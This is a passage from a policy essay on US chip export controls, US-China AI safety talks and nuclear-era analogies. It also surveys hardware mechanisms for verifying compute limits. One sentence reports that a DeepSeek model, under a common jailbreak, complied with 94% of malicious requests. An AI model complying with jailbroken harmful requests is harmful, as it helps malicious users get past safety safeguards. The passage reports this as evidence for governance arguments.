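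The result depends heavily on the assumption that strictness brings the year of self-sufficiency, T, forward from 10 to 7. If T fell only to 8, the two policies would win equal concessions at the start. If strictness delayed T to 12, strict denial would win concessions of 72. The evidence on Chinese chipmaking suggests that strictness sometimes hastens self-sufficiency and sometimes delays it. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers and may bring T forward, while refusing memory and EUV machines probably pushes it back. In this model, strictness about machines therefore looks more worthwhile than strictness about chips.

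The most serious omission is the coalition's own cost in releasing chips. Say that each unit of relief to China costs the coalition r, because it shrinks the lead, and that each unit China gives up is worth v to the coalition. Full relief then costs the coalition r × L × (T − t), and the most it can get in return is worth v × p × L × (T − t). A deal can pay for both only if

v × p > r

L and T have dropped out, so harsher denial does not by itself make a deal possible. It makes relief more valuable to China and more harmful to the coalition in the same proportion. If r is 1, v must exceed 1.25 when p is 0.8 and 1.67 when p is 0.6. A promise never to catch up probably hurts China about as much as it helps the United States, so v is close to 1, which is too low for a deal. A promise to test whether AI models can help someone develop biological weapons might burden China little and benefit both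 countries greatly. Whether a deal is possible may therefore depend more on what China is asked to promise than on how severe the controls are.

The model also treats China as a single actor weighing costs and benefits. It leaves out national pride, Beijing's power to retaliate by withholding minerals, and the different dates at which each kind of denial will stop hurting. It also uses a single value for p, although a Chinese leader might trust Trump to keep a deal until January 2029 and expect Congress or the next president to break it.

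### Three views of the lead and the talks

Anthropic believes that talks with China about AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead in capabilities, and argues that such a lead would increase American influence over Chinese safety practices. It wants the talks because, by its account, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

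This is plausible, since laboratories tend to study whoever is ahead of them. But Anthropic's paper names no commitment that would earn China any relief. In the model's terms, it proposes raising L and says little about p.

Critics think that denial makes the fear worse. They draw on the security dilemma, whose classic statement is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). With no authority above states to enforce agreements, even states satisfied with what they have struggle to reach shared goals, because the steps one takes for its own safety make the others less safe. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips fit the second condition well, since the same cluster can be used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks.

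Tegmark claims that only the machines would win a US-China race. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing undermines itself. If superhuman AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to sabotage the leader or go to war. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate AI risk, often add that a frightened competitor will cut corners on safety. Fu Ying of Tsinghua University, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the deteriorating relationship between the US and China was hurting joint work on AI's risks. Her country wants the controls lifted, though Western researchers have made the same complaint.

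If the trouble is misplaced fear, as Jervis describes, Washington can help by explaining its aims and showing restraint. If it is a commitment problem, as Fearon describes, explanation won't help, and both sides need some way to ensure that breaking the deal would leave either one worse off. Anthropic's assurances that it respects the Chinese people address the fear but not the commitment problem.

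A third view holds that governments talk when their leaders see an advantage in talking, regardless of chip controls. The historian John Maurer makes a similar case about the Cold War in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), which shows that Nixon and Kissinger pursued arms limits partly to improve America's position. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbour of Haiphong, the main port of the Soviet Union's ally North Vietnam. Two weeks later, with the CoCom embargo still in force, Leonid Brezhnev nevertheless received him in Moscow and signed the first strategic arms agreements with him.

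### The talks since 2022

American chip controls have tightened repeatedly within weeks of agreements to talk.

| Tightening of chip controls | Diplomacy around the same time |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first broad controls | November 2022: Biden and Xi meet in Bali, and climate talks that China had suspended in August resume |
| October 2023: second round | November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
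| December 2024: memory controls | November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026: rule on rented chips | September 2026: the two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Statements on keeping military AI under human control followed in November, the same month as the rule on rented chips.

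This record is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' view, that pressure on chips stops all conversation. Beijing has usually cut off talks for other reasons. It suspended climate talks in 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and halted nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The third view, about leaders' interests, explains the sequence best.

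These agreements don't rule out a subtler version of the critics' view, because none of them limits what either country may build, and neither side can check whether the other honours them. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first formal talks on AI, the Chinese delegation used the meeting to object to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. An incident channel doesn't require either country to give up anything, so the test of whether denial has damaged trust will come when somebody asks Beijing for a major concession.

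Anthropic's view has not been properly tested either, because it concerns a lead of 12 to 24 months and the measured lead has mostly been under a year.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, inspect everything else and punish violators, and the great powers could not veto the punishments. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

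Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would renounce the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and arrangements for control would follow. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition stopped it from going further.

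Washington was practising denial at the same time. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) describes how the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's good uranium, above all from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked decent ore and might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union mined poorer deposits in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, used designs obtained by spies and tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves had greatly overestimated T, the time the Soviet Union would need, and an American negotiator who believed him had little reason to compromise.

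American secrecy about the atomic bomb probably did not ruin the Baruch Plan, the 1946 offer to put atomic energy under international control, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubts that a different American policy would have changed Stalin's mind. The lessons for AI are mostly about the order of denial and offer, and about the risk of overestimating how long denial will delay a rival.

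The analogy fails in two ways. First, Baruch offered to place America's own programme under international control, which is more than any advocate of the chip coalition has proposed. Second, the United States had little left to withhold once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, whereas AI chips go out of date, so a laboratory has to keep buying better ones.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

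After 1946, American law forbade sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain started its own programme, tested a bomb in 1952 and had a hydrogen bomb by 1957. In 1958 the United States restored cooperation through an agreement that is still in force. Twelve years of denial evidently did not spoil the relationship. But Britain was an ally, and it regained American help only after showing that it could build these weapons alone.

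President Eisenhower had changed course towards everyone else in December 1953 by proposing Atoms for Peace. The United States would supply research reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully and accept inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took over much of the inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange part of international law. Under its Article III, members may export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

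In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Alliances are a large part of the reason, since countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

Scholars disagree about whether civilian reactors make proliferation more likely. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Nicholas Miller replies in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that energy programmes also make a weapons effort easier to detect and the country more vulnerable to sanctions. Both may be right, since Fuhrmann counts help of every kind and Miller looks at countries that went on to run power programmes. Supplying chips could likewise strengthen the buyer while giving the seller something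 to inspect and cut off.

This comparison, too, fails for China. The treaty's bargain was for states without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, the rival superpower, joined without giving up any of its arsenal. China's position is now much closer to the Soviet Union's than to Mexico's or Sweden's. Nuclear inspection is also easier, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and count fuel rods, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it computes.

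### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in May 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main nuclear exporting countries began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common guidelines in 1978. From 1992 members would sell reactors and fuel only to the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to inspection, which India refused to do.

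Denial badly hurt India's electricity supply. The government had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had under 3,000, and by 2007 its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium. But Indian engineers learned to design and build their own reactors, and in 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again. India reacted similarly in the 1980s when Washington, fearing that a powerful Cray supercomputer would help weapons work, refused to supply it and offered a weaker one. India bought the weaker machine, founded a national centre for supercomputing in 1988 and unveiled its own design in 1991, which was useful but well behind the fastest American machines.

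In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civilian nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 the Group exempted India from its rule. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection and to continue its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed out of the treaty.

A generation of denial had therefore not spoiled a later deal. It had delayed India's nuclear power programme without stopping the bomb, and the final bargain required much less of India than the suppliers had demanded. Bush mainly wanted to bring India closer as a counterweight to China, which again suggests that leaders' interests matter more than past grievances.

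But India, unlike a laboratory competing at the frontier of AI, did not need to keep pace with its suppliers. A modest arsenal takes a limited amount of plutonium and stays useful for decades, so India could live with a slow programme. The chip coalition could also hold together more easily than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good the Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. However, China can retaliate by withholding minerals and has a far larger industry than India had.

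### Designs for a believable offer

The simplest improvement would be for the coalition to publish its conditions for ending the controls. BIS could announce, for example, that it would license a given class of chip once Chinese laboratories let outside experts test their strongest models. Beijing would then face a definite demand instead of an open-ended one, and could judge in public whether Washington had kept its promise.

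American politics makes such a promise hard to keep. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade relations with the Soviet Union to freedom to emigrate, mainly for Soviet Jews. The barriers to emigration fell around 1990, and presidents then waived the trade restriction every year. Congress did not repeal it for Russia until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. A Chinese negotiator could fairly expect the same treatment, because one administration would set the conditions and its successors would have to grant the relief.

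Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose rules for frontier AI met the standards of a new International AI Agency, which would judge compliance. Countries outside the agreement would have a clear path back into the market, because members would reassess them once they complied.

The agreement would begin with a chip registry, to which as few as six companies would report, and then add audits and security features in the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase. Advanced chips go out of date quickly, so if a state stopped complying, members could resume the pressure by withholding newer ones. Schelling says a coercer must be able to resume pressure when compliance takes time.

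Belfield himself lists three objections to the agreement: it would encourage smuggling and home-grown substitutes, it would divide the world into countries that may and may not have a powerful technology, and China might see it as hostile. He replies to the third that existing controls offered China no way to regain access, which was truer in 2024 than it is now that the US licenses some H200 sales to China.

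Time is a bigger problem. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades, since the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. If Chinese firms supply most of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, T − t will have shrunk before the agency starts work. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start without China.

A coalition could also sell chips with verifiable limits on what they can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes limiting the connections between groups of chips as one of the more promising methods. In its example, 128 chips exchange data with one another at full speed but have only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. The group can answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it cannot easily join other groups to train a large model.

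Rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose the groups are training a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in 2 bytes each, and have to exchange all of them at every update. Through a link of 1 gigabit a second, one exchange takes

2,000 gigabytes / 0.125 gigabytes per second = 16,000 seconds

or nearly four and a half hours. A run of 100,000 updates would last about 50 years. Researchers have found ways to exchange far less data, and if they cut it 500-fold, the same run would take about five weeks. Scher and Thiergart accordingly count progress in such methods among the main threats to verification.

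Other designs put the limit inside the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes caps on the number of operations and offline licences, under which a chip stops working at full capacity until its owner obtains a new licence. An expiring licence would address Amodei's complaint that a seller cannot take chips back. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a secure processor monitors the chip and a sealed case destroys it if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one form of this within two years and fit it to existing chips, though most methods in their survey need years of research.

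The strongest objection is that China may not want such chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to release the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in it. Nvidia denied there were any. A chip that openly contained a remote limit would confirm the suspicion, and every expiring licence would give Washington a new chance to break its word. Both would lower the buyer's p, even though the limit reassures the seller. A jointly run licensing body might help, but the coalition would have to share control of it with Beijing.

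The two sides could instead exchange concessions in small steps. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something like this for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side makes a modest concession, announces what it hopes for in return and goes further only if the other responds. If China made the model's whole concession of 48 in advance, it would risk all 48 on Washington's promise. If the two sides divided the exchange into eight equal steps, China would risk only 6 at a time, and Washington would forfeit all the remaining steps by cheating on one.

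Iran and six powers exchanged concessions this way in an interim agreement of November 2013. Iran diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium in stages, and the powers released $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in instalments. Both sides largely kept their commitments, and the full agreement followed in 2015. Staging did not stop the United States from leaving that agreement in 2018. The Busan truce on tariffs and minerals already uses similar staging.

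Chips suit this method poorly because their effects are hard to undo. If a deal collapsed at the fourth step, a Chinese laboratory would keep every model it had trained on the chips from the first three, while Beijing could take just a day to withdraw a promise about testing. Washington could reduce the risk by starting with older chips, which lose their value soonest, but Beijing has already shown with the H200 how little it will concede for those.
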